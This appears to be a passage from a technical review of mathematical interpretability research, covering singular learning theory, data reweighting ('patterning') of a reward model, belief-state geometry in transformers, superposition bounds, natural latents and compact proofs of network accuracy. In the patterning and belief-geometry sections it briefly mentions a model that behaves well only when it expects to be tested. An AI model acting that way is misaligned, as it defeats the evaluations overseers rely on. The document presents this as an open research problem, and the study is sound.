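In 2023, Zhongtian Chen, Murfet and colleagues looked for similar jumps in a small network that has to store more features than it has dimensions. Its solutions arrange the features in regular polygons. The researchers found that as a Bayesian learner gets more data, it moves from simple arrangements with a high loss to complex ones with a low loss, and that gradient descent passes through the same arrangements during training.

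Hoogland and colleagues then tracked the coefficient in a two-layer transformer with 3 million weights over 50,000 training steps. The coefficient changed in distinct periods, which coincided with changes in what the model could do. The model learned common pairs of words, then longer phrases, and then formed an induction circuit, which completes a phrase by copying what followed it earlier in the text. The coefficient can therefore reveal a change that a smooth loss curve might hide, but it doesn't identify the new structure, which the researchers had to do separately.

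Ji and colleagues tested whether the geometry matches the mechanism in a larger model, using 154 saved checkpoints of Pythia-1B and the simple task of predicting the correct closing bracket. Without using the geometry, they identified the parts of the model that do this by switching parts off and measuring the effect. Then they measured how steeply the loss rises around each of 144 components. Changes in a component's steepness between successive checkpoints had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its importance to the task. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so a rise in one component's steepness is weak evidence about that component. The correlation also involves ordinary curvature rather than the learning coefficient, so it is unclear how much the singular part of the theory adds at this scale.

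### Linking structure to examples

A developer who wants to change a network's structure needs to know which training examples affect it. A susceptibility measures this. If $\phi$ is some property of the weights, such as the loss due to one component, and $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, the susceptibility is

$$\chi_i = -\,\text{Cov}\big[\phi,\; \ell_i - L\big],$$

where the covariance is over sets of weights near the trained one. Suppose that $\phi$ tends to be low in the sets that do well on example $i$. Giving the example more influence makes those sets more probable, which lowers $\phi$, so $\chi_i$ is negative. The researchers can calculate this for every example from one collection of sampled weights, without retraining.

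*Structural Inference* (2025) introduced the method on a model with 3 million weights, where it separated groups of components with known functions. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) grouped text by its susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights, and found 510 interpretable clusters. About half of these matched features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break activations into simpler parts. This agreement is reassuring because the two methods use different information. Levine reports that Timaeus has since found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a model with 1.4 billion weights.

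### Choosing data to produce a structure

Wang and Murfet run the calculation in reverse, which they call patterning. They choose a change in $\phi$ and calculate the smallest reweighting of the training data that should produce it. They tried this on the induction circuit in the 3-million-weight transformer, using susceptibilities to find the words in the training text most closely linked to the circuit. These were mostly repeats of earlier phrases. They then weighted those words at 0, 1, 2 or 4 times the usual amount and retrained the model four times at each setting. With a weight of 0, induction almost entirely failed to form. With a weight of 4, it formed sooner, and the models often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. The method found the repeated phrases from the geometry, though anyone who knew what the circuit does could have guessed that they encourage it.

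Their other experiment is closer to the safety problem. They trained transformers to recognise correctly nested brackets, such as (()), but left out sequences like ))(( that have equal numbers of each bracket in the wrong order. A network can therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting. Testing it on the omitted sequences shows which method it learned. Of 100 networks trained on the original data, most learned to count, and the average accuracy on the omitted sequences was 31%.

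Wang and Murfet calculated how each training example affects the two solutions' learning coefficients. If $\chi_i^{N}$ is the susceptibility for nesting and $\chi_i^{C}$ the one for counting, then to encourage nesting one should give more weight to examples with a high value of

$$\chi_i^{C} - \chi_i^{N}.$$

They found two kinds of example with large differences and added more of each to separate training sets. Adding sequences that were correctly nested except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end raised the coefficient of the nesting solution. All 100 networks trained on this set learned to count, and their accuracy on the omitted sequences fell to 0.4%. Adding sequences with nearly equal numbers of each bracket, often in the wrong order, raised the average accuracy to 49.7%.

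So they could influence how the networks generalised using only examples on which both methods agree. But the second change didn't work the way the theory predicted. The added sequences were meant to make counting more complex, but they made both solutions simpler, especially nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest the changes to the data were too large for the calculation, which is exact only for very small changes.

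### A model with nine billion weights

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) moved from synthetic tasks to a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training. Reward models tend to give higher scores to long answers with a lot of formatting. The benchmark RM-Bench measures this with "easy" comparisons, where the better answer is also the more elaborate one, and "hard" comparisons, where the worse answer is more elaborate. The researchers calculated susceptibilities for 74,508 training pairs and reweighted the pairs to raise the loss on easy comparisons and lower it on hard ones. One version used three overall targets, and another used fifteen, with separate targets for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety question.

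| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

As a side effect, the three-target version lowered accuracy on easy comparisons from 96.3% to 52.2% for safety questions that a model should answer rather than refuse. Wang and colleagues traced the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a short refusal. The reweighting had given these pairs little influence because the preferred answer was longer. Restoring their normal weight reduced the drop from 44 points to 13 without losing the improvement on hard comparisons. One advantage of intervening on individual examples is that researchers can find and fix mistakes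 like this.

The gain on hard comparisons is less impressive as engineering. Another method, which suppresses formatting features while the model runs, gained 13.2 points on a different reward model without retraining. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 graphics processors. The evaluation also wasn't independent, because the researchers used RM-Bench to define their targets and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing among them. The result is stronger evidence that susceptibilities contain useful information about a large model than it is that patterning is the best way to remove this bias.

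This 9-billion-weight model is the largest on which researchers have used these measurements so far. Ji and colleagues mention earlier work on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Wang and colleagues also reused the weighting from the 9-billion model to train one with 27 billion weights, but they made no new measurements on the larger model. The weighting improved its accuracy on hard comparisons by 13.6 points. On Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture, the gain was only 2.8 points.

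### Gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner

Watanabe's theorem applies to a learner that considers every possible set of weights, but gradient descent follows a single path and may never get near the solution with the lowest free energy. Also, the switch at 4,200 examples happens as the amount of data grows, whereas the stages that Hoogland and colleagues observed happen over time within one training run. Using the theorem to explain those stages requires a further assumption about how training time relates to the amount of data.

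Wang and Murfet concede that the link is a hypothesis, but they cite some theoretical and empirical support for it and count their own experiments as further evidence. They used Bayesian theory to design the data, then trained the networks with gradient descent, and the networks mostly changed in the predicted direction. Levine adds that other researchers have derived stochastic gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian update.

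The bracket experiment also gives a reason to doubt that free energy determines which solution gradient descent finds. If one solution's coefficient is lower by 1 and the losses are equal, a Bayesian learner with 10,000 examples assigns it about 10,000 times the probability of the other. Yet some networks trained on the original data learn counting and others learn nesting, depending on their random starting weights and the order of the examples. Unless the two coefficients are almost identical, free energy seems to describe only a tendency in gradient descent.

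Levine proposes settling the question in linear networks, where researchers can calculate both sides exactly. They would have to prove or refute that a quantity like the learning coefficient rises each time the loss drops a step. The definition also needs work, because the local learning coefficient is defined only at a minimum, and between drops the network is near a saddle point, where the loss still falls in some directions.

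### From geometry to values

Even if gradient descent did favour solutions with a low coefficient, developers might not want those solutions. For example, moving right is arguably simpler than finding a coin. Levine points out that the theory does not show that the selected solution is the intended one rather than a shortcut, and that the guarantee of an error around $\lambda/n$ covers only new data from the same source as the training data. It is also unclear whether simple solutions are easier to understand. Levine leaves this open even for a network with nine hidden neurons that adds numbers modulo 5.

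Patterning partly answers this objection, because a developer can use it to make an unwanted solution less likely instead of hoping that the good one is simpler. But the developer must be able to tell the two solutions apart. In the bracket experiment, Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 networks whose answers to the omitted sequences showed which solution they had learned. For the reward model, they had a benchmark with known correct answers. Nobody has a comparable test for a model that behaves well only when it expects to be tested.

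Resolution's founders accept this limitation and say the theory might provide "the knobs" for influencing a model but not the settings. They hope scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems, will provide the settings. The agenda's value for safety therefore depends partly on progress in a separate field.

### A general theory of deep learning

Singular learning theory is one of several attempts to explain training mathematically. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that these attempts are starting to form a science, which it calls learning mechanics. It points to networks whose training equations have exact solutions, simple laws that relate a model's loss to its size, and similar internal structure in networks trained on different tasks. Developers can already use some of this theory to choose a learning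 rate (the size of each training step) on a small model and reuse it on a much larger one. The paper describes singular learning theory as pursuing the same goal with different tools.

They also respond to the objection that AI will understand itself before people understand it. They argue that people will still need to oversee AI systems, and that a theory people can read would help. ARC, by contrast, is willing to accept explanations that nobody can read. Simon and colleagues add that governments will struggle to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly.

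Learning mechanics, the theory Simon and colleagues describe, mostly predicts averages and other coarse statistics, so it could miss rare catastrophic behaviour. They place interpretability between learning mechanics and the study of a model's goals and personality. Learning mechanics would probably contribute to safety most directly by testing interpretability researchers' assumptions about how networks store concepts. One problem Simon and colleagues hope to see solved within ten years is how to formally define a "feature", a network's internal version of a concept.

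## Theories of what networks represent internally

Interpretability researchers usually find a pattern in a network's activations and then decide what it means. Some theorists instead start from the training data or the task, derive what the activations should contain, and then check whether they do. If this worked, "feature" would have a definition that doesn't depend on which patterns people recognise.

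Computational mechanics, which grew out of the study of prediction in chaotic systems, is the theory with the most experimental support. Adam Shai and Paul Riechers apply it to neural networks at Simplex, a research group they founded.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

Suppose a source of symbols has two hidden states, A and B. In state A it emits x with probability 0.8 and y with probability 0.2, and in state B these probabilities are swapped. After each symbol it switches state with probability 0.1. Someone who sees only the symbols can't know which state the source is in, but can update the probability of each state after every symbol. Theorists call these probabilities a belief state.

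The two states start out equally likely. If the first symbol is x, Bayes' rule raises the probability of A to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8.$$

The source may then have switched, so the probability of A before the next symbol is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. Repeating the two steps for x and then y gives the rest of this table:

| Symbol | Probability of A before it | After Bayes' rule | After the possible switch |
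|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.740 |
| x | 0.740 | 0.919 | 0.835 |
| y | 0.835 | 0.559 | 0.547 |

The sequence x, y, x contains the same symbols in a different order but leads to a belief of 0.702, so a network that only counted symbols would predict less well.

For any number of hidden states, let $\eta$ be the row of probabilities. Let $T^{(x)}$ be the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a source in state $i$ emits x and moves to state $j$. The new belief is

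$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. With three states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty.

A perfect predictor has to distinguish any two histories that imply different futures, even if both histories give the same probabilities for the next symbol. Shai, Marzen and colleagues therefore predicted that a trained transformer's activations would contain the belief states, arranged in the same shape as in the triangle (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, 2024).

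Shai et al. (2024) trained a small transformer on strings from Mess3, a source with three hidden states and three symbols. The correct belief after each input is a set of probabilities for the three hidden states, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and together these points form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64 final activations to the correct belief for each input. The map's outputs reproduced the fractal, which became sharper as training went on and also appeared for inputs left out of the fit. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every input to the middle of the triangle, so the fitting procedure alone can't produce the fractal.

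Another of their sources emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both. It has 36 belief states, many with identical predictions for the next bit. The researchers could recover the belief states only by combining activations from all the layers. Distances between the recovered points matched the distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than they matched the distances between next-bit predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$).

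The mathematics requires the network to contain the information, but does not require that a linear map be able to extract it. Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Training tends to produce the linear arrangement, and a trained network without one would be evidence against that tendency, not against the theory of prediction.

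### How a transformer could update a belief

The 2024 experiment found beliefs but not the calculation that produces them. Bayes' rule works through the symbols one at a time, while an attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from earlier positions, adds up a separate contribution from each one. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what the update becomes under this restriction. It starts from the initial belief and adds the change that each symbol would cause on its own, reduced according to how long ago the symbol came. In the two-state example, the sum for x, x, y is

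$$0.5 + 0.154 + 0.192 - 0.240 = 0.606,$$

compared with the exact belief of 0.547. After three x's it is 1.09, which isn't even a probability.

For Mess3, this predicts one fractal after the attention layer and a different one after the next layer corrects the sum. It also predicts that attention weights shrink by a constant factor with each token of distance. Piotrowski and colleagues found all of this in trained transformers, with some deviations they have not yet explained.

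Simplex has also tested the theory's predictions about behaviour by training networks on tosses from 29 coins, whose chances of heads ranged from 1/30 to 29/30. If the tosses in a prompt come from the fair coin, an ideal predictor should get worse at first. After one head, it gives another head a probability of 66%, which raises its expected loss from 1 bit to 1.07. The loss then gradually returns to 1. The trained networks showed this temporary rise. In a funding application on Manifund, Simplex proposed using this kind of analysis to settle whether learning from examples in a prompt is merely recognition of a familiar task or a potentially dangerous form of optimisation inside the model. The coin experiment is a case of recognition, but it can't rule out optimisation in larger models.

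### From toy sources towards real text

Real text has far too many hidden states behind it for a network to give each its own dimension. A network can save space by using a more general kind of belief. Some sources would take infinitely many ordinary hidden states to model, but only a few dimensions if the beliefs follow equations like those of quantum theory. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) reports finding these compact beliefs in transformers and recurrent networks run on ordinary computers.

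A network can also track independent parts of the world separately. Five sources with three-dimensional states have a joint state with $3^5 = 243$ dimensions, and a joint belief varies in 242 of them because probabilities add up to 1. Five separate beliefs vary in only $5 \times 2 = 10$. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) merged five such sources into a single stream of 432 symbols, with nothing to indicate that there were five. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, while a joint belief would have needed 135. Results were similar in a network of width 480, which had ample room for the joint belief.

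They then replaced some symbols with random ones. This makes it inaccurate to track the five beliefs separately, because evidence that a symbol is noise should affect all of them at once. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred steps, and used more dimensions later if there was a lot of noise. The hypothesis could easily have failed here, which makes this one of the better tests of any theory of representation.

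Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to English. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while a program pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions, arranged in a ring. At each token (a word or part of a word), the program kept the same direction with 95% probability and otherwise moved to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million weights on the text alone. A linear map from the new model's activations matched an ideal observer's belief about the current direction with an $R^2$ of 0.49. It identified the direction correctly 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer.

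A control model, trained on text in which the direction jumped at random, scored 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore comes from distinguishing the eight directions rather than representing how they follow one another. The evidence for the ring is stronger. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight states in a circle, the true order fitted the model's average activations best, whereas in the control models it ranked near the middle.

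In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief-like shapes in Gemma-2-9B without knowing the true hidden states, because nobody knows them for ordinary text. In 5 of 13 candidate groups of features, position in a triangle or similar shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. This was true of none of the three random groups. The comparison is weak, because all three would fail about 23% of the time even if random groups passed as often as the candidates. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

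In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) used a small neural network to estimate a poker hand's chance of winning from the activations of a GPT-2 model trained on simulated games. The estimates' correlation with the true chances was only 0.59, even though the small network can do some of the calculation itself.

### What a good fit proves

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) applied the linear test to both trained and untrained transformers, using three sources with four hidden states. For the source whose symbols reveal most about the state, the error was 0.029 for trained networks and 0.032 for untrained ones. For the other two sources, the errors were practically the same. A linear map from the last four symbols did at least as well as the trained network in all three cases. Presumably an untrained network scrambles its recent inputs without losing them,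 so a linear map can still recover the belief from its activations.

This doesn't explain the Mess3 fractal, which emerged gradually during training, or the ring that was missing from Jerpelea's controls. But it means that a good linear fit alone is not evidence that a network has learned anything. Interventions are more informative. X replaced an activation with one from another sequence and measured how much the predictions changed. Replacements from a different hidden state changed predictions more than replacements from the same state, and the difference ranged from only 0.002 to 0.227 nats (a unit of information) across sources.

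A network can also get only so close to the ideal. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained a transformer on Mess3 for 100 times as long as the 2024 experiment. The fit to the Bayesian beliefs improved for about 30 million steps, then got worse and began to level off. Finite transformers can't calculate these beliefs exactly, so training may be converging on a nearby representation that they can calculate. The theory doesn't yet predict how close that representation should be to the Bayesian beliefs.

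If the theory holds for large models, safety researchers would know in advance what shape to look for and how to change a model's belief without distorting it. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Llama-3.2-1B lists of numbers drawn from normal distributions and found that its activations for different averages lie along a curve. When they moved the activations in a straight line from an average of 300 towards 700, the model's predictions were spread too widely by the halfway point. Moving them along the curve kept the spread much closer to the correct value.

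One belief that matters for safety is a model's estimate of whether someone is testing it. But unlike with Mess3, researchers can't calculate the correct value of that belief for each prompt, so they would have no values to fit a map to or check it against.

### Computing with more features than neurons

The factored networks had more capacity than they needed. Many interpretability researchers think language models, by contrast, represent more features than they have neurons by giving features overlapping directions. The researchers call this superposition.

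For example, three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120° apart. A feature's reading is the overlap between the activations and its direction, with negative values replaced by zero. If only the first feature is active, the three readings are 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are active, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If all three are active, they cancel out and every reading is 0. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once.

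A wide layer can store far more features than it has neurons because random directions hardly overlap. A layer of 4,096 neurons can hold more than $10^{17}$ directions, no two of which overlap by more than 0.2. In general, storing $m$ features can take as few as $\log m$ neurons, up to a constant factor.

Computing new features takes far more neurons than representing them. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that for a broad class of tasks, a network that computes $m$ features needs at least about $\sqrt{m \log m}$ neurons and $m \log m$ weights. The bound comes from a counting argument. Suppose a layer must rearrange $m$ features into an arbitrary order. There are $m!$ possible orders, and each needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least $\log_2(m!)$ bits, which is roughly $m \log_2 m$. A layer of $n$ neurons has about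 $n^2$ weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, $n$ must be at least about $\sqrt{m \log m}$.

A layer of 4,096 neurons has about 16.8 million weights. At one usable bit per weight, it could reorder at most about 914,000 features, or 223 per neuron. At four bits per weight, the limit is about 3.3 million features. Adler and Shavit also designed networks that compute the AND of chosen pairs of features using about $\sqrt{m \log m}$ neurons and $m \log^2 m$ weights, so the lower bounds are nearly tight.

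In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) showed that a single layer can approximately compute the AND of every pair of $m$ features with about $m^{2/3}$ neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. A million features, which form 500 billion pairs, would need about 10,000 neurons. Adler and Shavit's limit doesn't apply here because their counting argument assumes that the weights have to record which of many functions to compute, and computing the AND of every pair is a single function. Hänni and colleagues also showed that adding error-correcting layers lets a deep network of width $d$ imitate a sparse logic circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$, which is about 262,000 features per layer for a network of width 4,096.

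A later paper, *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025), defines a layer as computing in superposition if it has fewer neurons than the features it computes. Whether a layer meets this definition depends on how one describes its computation. Suppose a neuron responds when at least two of its three inputs are on. One could describe it as computing one feature, "at least two", or as computing the AND of each of the three pairs and combining the results. It computes in superposition only under the second description.

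These results matter for sparse autoencoders, which can only break activations into a fixed list of directions. The list Levinson used has 16,384 directions, about 4.6 per dimension of the layer, whereas the bounds allow hundreds per dimension. If trained networks come close to the bounds, lists of this size miss most of the features. The constructions don't show that trained networks come close, because the researchers chose the weights by hand and training may not find anything similar.

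Sparse autoencoders rest on the assumption that features would all be at right angles if the network had enough neurons. Shai and colleagues argued in 2026 that this is wrong for belief states, because two belief states in a triangle are close together due to the similar predictions they lead to, and extra neurons wouldn't separate them. An autoencoder might split the triangle among several features, none of which corresponds to a hidden state.

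Experiments can't refute the bounds, but they could show that the bounds don't matter in practice by finding that large models have many features active at once, or compute fewer features than they have neurons. If the theory does apply, it gives safety researchers a rough upper limit on how many features an audit must cover, which would help them judge how much a given list of features might be missing.

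### Concepts that translate between models

Even a complete list of a model's features would not show which of them match human concepts. John Wentworth and David Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee a match. Two agents, who could be a person and a network, agree on the probabilities of everything they observe, but may explain it with different hidden variables, or latents. In the simplest case the observations have two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent is natural if it satisfies two conditions:

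- **Mediation:** given the latent, $X_1$ provides no further information about $X_2$.
- **Redundancy:** $X_1$ alone determines the latent, and so does $X_2$ alone.

The bias of a coin is approximately natural if the two parts are batches of 1,000 tosses each. The batches are independent given the bias, and either one is enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.016. If each part were a single toss, the tosses would still be independent given the bias, but neither would be enough to estimate it accurately.

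The theorem has a short proof in the exact case. Suppose one agent, Alice, has a redundant latent, so that it equals both $f(X_1)$ and $g(X_2)$. Another agent, Bob, has a latent that mediates, so $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given Bob's latent. Then $f(X_1)$ and $g(X_2)$ are also independent given Bob's latent. Since they are always equal, they must be constant once Bob's latent is fixed, which means that Bob's latent determines Alice's. If both latents are natural, each determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that weaker conditions would not guarantee a translation, and that approximate versions of the conditions guarantee an approximate translation.

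The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but the agents still have to find it. It also doesn't show that trained networks form natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuitive reason to expect this: a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a system with limited capacity should tend to use it. Some evidence supports this indirectly. The same belief geometry appears in transformers and recurrent networks, and Simon and colleagues point to similar structure in networks trained on different tasks. But similarity alone doesn't show that the shared structure satisfies either condition.

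A direct test would take a variable that satisfies both conditions in the training data and look for it in several networks that predict the data well. If researchers often couldn't find it, the theorem would still be true but wouldn't help much in understanding networks. The redundancy condition is hard to meet. In Jerpelea's text, each token carries 0.05 to 0.1 nats of information about the planted state. A typical stretch of 20 tokens therefore provides 1 to 2 nats, less than the 2.08 nats needed to identify one of eight equally likely states.

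If important human concepts are natural latents, safety researchers can expect a model to have something that corresponds to them. But a natural latent must be recoverable from each part of the evidence, and this redundancy condition is likely to fail in some of the cases that matter most. For example, when someone tampers with one sensor, the others may show no sign of it, so the tampering cannot be recovered from their readings.

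## Proofs about what a trained network does

A linear map can fit an untrained network about as well as a trained one, so a good fit is weak evidence of understanding. A stricter test is whether an explanation of the network helps prove what the network does. If the explanation is right and covers everything that matters, a proof based on it should be much shorter than checking every input, and the behavior it guarantees should be close to the network's actual behavior.

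In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove what trained networks do, using networks small enough to check completely. ARC funded the work and later used the same task to compare heuristic estimates with proved bounds.

### The largest of four numbers

The networks receive $K$ whole numbers between 0 and 63 and should output the largest. Each is a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP. The main experiment used $K = 4$ and 151 networks trained from different random seeds. On average, they gave the right answer for 99.92% of sequences.

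The researchers first used ordinary interpretability methods to work out how the networks do this. A network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives a number that is smaller by one, and then copies whatever it attends to. If the input is 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets about 53% of the attention. If the other numbers are much smaller, the 50 gets nearly all of the attention.

A proof here consists of a program that reads a network's weights and returns a number, and a written argument that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy. The written argument is short, so the researchers measure a proof's length by the number of operations the program performs.

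### Fewer cases

The longest proof consists of running the network on all $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ sequences. It gives the exact accuracy, but each extra number in the sequence multiplies the work by 64. The shortest proof shows only that accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of any network. Without understanding how the network works, one can only produce a proof between these extremes by running it on some of the sequences. Running it on half of them can prove a lower bound on accuracy of at most 50%.

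To do better, the proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Take the sequence 50, 12, 31, 20. The network gets it right if it prefers 50 to every wrong answer. For any one wrong answer, multiplying through by the total attention turns this condition into a sum with one term per number:

$$A_{50} + A_{12} + A_{31} + A_{20} > 0.$$

Each term is the attention that a number attracts, times the lead it gives 50 over the wrong answer. The terms also depend on the last number, 20, because the network reads its answer off at that position. Now suppose the network is right on 50, 12, 12, 20 and on 50, 31, 31, 20. Then

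$$A_{50} + 2A_{12} + A_{20} > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad A_{50} + 2A_{31} + A_{20} > 0,$$

and averaging the two gives the first inequality, so nobody has to check the original sequence. The order of the numbers has a slight effect, and the proof allows for it by assuming the worst order.

The proof therefore needs only the largest number $m$, the last number, which is at most $m$, and one other number below $m$. That leaves

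$$\sum_{m=0}^{63} (m+1)\,m = 87{,}360$$

combinations, plus a few sequences with no third number. For each combination the proof tries up to three possible counts of the third number.

The saving grows quickly with $K$. For $K = 20$ there are about $10^{36}$ sequences but still only 87,360 combinations, each with more possible counts. Gross and colleagues proved an average accuracy of at least 88.4% for such networks in under two minutes. They estimate that checking every sequence would take about $2^{70}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3.

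### Shorter proofs, weaker guarantees

A still shorter proof has to cover many combinations of three numbers at once instead of checking each one. It can do this because the attention a number gets depends mainly on its size and hardly at all on the last number. The proof groups all the numbers well below the largest and assumes that the network does as badly on each as on the worst of them.

The table gives averages over the 151 networks for $K = 4$. The third column measures how much of the behaviour the explanation leaves unspecified, as the number of values still needed to describe it fully.

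| What the proof uses | Operations | Values left open | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it runs every input | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ | 99.92% |
| Each number contributes a separate term | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ | 95.3% |
| Also, attention depends mainly on size | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one algebraic trick | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ | 34.9% |

The trick in the last row addresses a common reason for loose bounds, which is minimising related terms separately. Suppose a proof needs the smallest value of $f + g$, where $f = y$ and $g = z - y$, with $y$ either 0 or 10 and $z$ either 0 or 1. The true minimum is 0. Minimising $f$ and $g$ separately gives $0 - 10 = -10$, because it lets $y$ be 0 in $f$ and 10 in $g$. If the proof first moves the average of $g$ over $z$, which is $0.5 - y$, from $g$ into $f$, the two minima are 0.5 and $-0.5$, which add up to the true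 minimum. This rearrangement doubled the proved accuracy with almost no extra computation.

The researchers tried 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variations on the last two rows, and found a clear trade-off in which shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. Some proofs assumed that attention depends only on size. Among those of the same length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that fit this assumption more closely. Researchers can therefore use a proof to judge how much an explanation simplifies and how accurate it is. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) likewise credits the method with directly optimising for accuracy and simplicity, though Jaburi has also worked on compact proofs with Gross.

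There is less evidence that the method helps discover explanations. Gross and colleagues knew how the networks worked before they wrote the proofs, and they concede that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights.

### Small errors that add up

The networks' attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. The product has one component, corresponding to size, that is about 620 times as strong as the next. The rest looks like noise and has almost no effect on the answers. A proof can confirm this by multiplying out the matrices, but the shortest possible proof must avoid that step. It has to simplify each matrix separately and assume that the four leftover parts combine in the worst possible way.

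For example, suppose that every entry of the four leftover matrices is $+\delta$ or $-\delta$ at random. Because the network is 32 neurons wide, each entry of their product is a sum of $32^3 = 32{,}768$ terms of size $\delta^4$. The terms mostly cancel, so the sum typically has magnitude of about $\sqrt{32{,}768}\,\delta^4 \approx 181\,\delta^4$. The worst case is $32{,}768\,\delta^4$, about 181 times larger.

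In the experiments, multiplying out the attention matrices took on the order of $64^2 \times 32 = 131{,}072$ operations and gave a proved accuracy of 70.2%. Using an approximation with about half as many operations lowered this only to 67.5%, but cutting the work to the order of $64 \times 32 = 2{,}048$ operations lowered it to 31.6%.

Gross and colleagues call this "compounding structureless error" and consider it the main obstacle to their approach. In *40* (Filan, 2025), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Gross uses the analogy of explaining how a person grows. A proof would have to describe the growth processes and also show that nothing in the body acts like a lethal poison.

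The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why not just multiply the matrices, since that takes little computation compared with running every input. Gross agreed that this would work for a network made only of matrices. But most networks have nonlinear functions between the matrices, and a proof has to consider all the ways these might interact, which can take as much work as running every input.

### Larger networks

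Follow-up work added a nonlinear layer. Gross described networks trained on modular addition (addition on a clock face), whose neurons approximate an integral. Each neuron acts like one of the rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. For that part of the network, this explanation reduced the length of the proof from roughly the number of weights times the number of inputs to roughly their sum. With 10,000 of each, that would be 20,000 operations instead of 100 million. However, the bound was loose because some rectangles are too big and others too small, and nobody could explain why these errors cancel as well as they do.

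Each of these proofs needed people to work out an argument for a particular task. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), Gross and other researchers set out a general recipe. It starts from a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on many layers of a network at once. The proof treats the crosscoder's features as if they were the network's real activations, then bounds the difference layer by layer:

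$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l.$$

Here $\varepsilon_l$ is the bound on the error after layer $l$, $K_l$ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference, and $\tau_l$ is the error the layer adds, partly from interactions between features. If every layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.01, the bound is 0.01 after one layer, about 10 after ten layers and over 10,000 after twenty.

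The researchers applied the recipe to a language model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. They obtained a meaningful bound within a single MLP layer, but the bound for the whole model was too loose to rule out anything of interest. They reduced the interactions by training the crosscoder so that one feature dominates each neuron. Keeping only the dominant features then preserved 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovers, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. This improves one of the error terms, but $K_l$ still multiplies the remaining error.

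### When the network is to blame

A guarantee can be weak because the proof is crude or because the network really does behave badly on some inputs. Ladner and Althoff (2026) distinguished these causes in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they studied how far a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can be from a model's real activations when someone rewords the input. They used a verifier to calculate an upper bound on the error and an attack to search for inputs that make the error large. The true worst case lies between the upper bound and the largest error the attack finds.

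Both numbers rose in later layers of GPT-2, so the autoencoders are less faithful there, and a better verifier would not change that. Training one autoencoder with the verifier's bound as part of its loss reduced the certified error by about 90%. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could prove for only two or three of its 20 strongest features that they would survive a rewording. They attribute this partly to the language model, whose next-word prediction changed in 21% of cases when they replaced a single word with a synonym.

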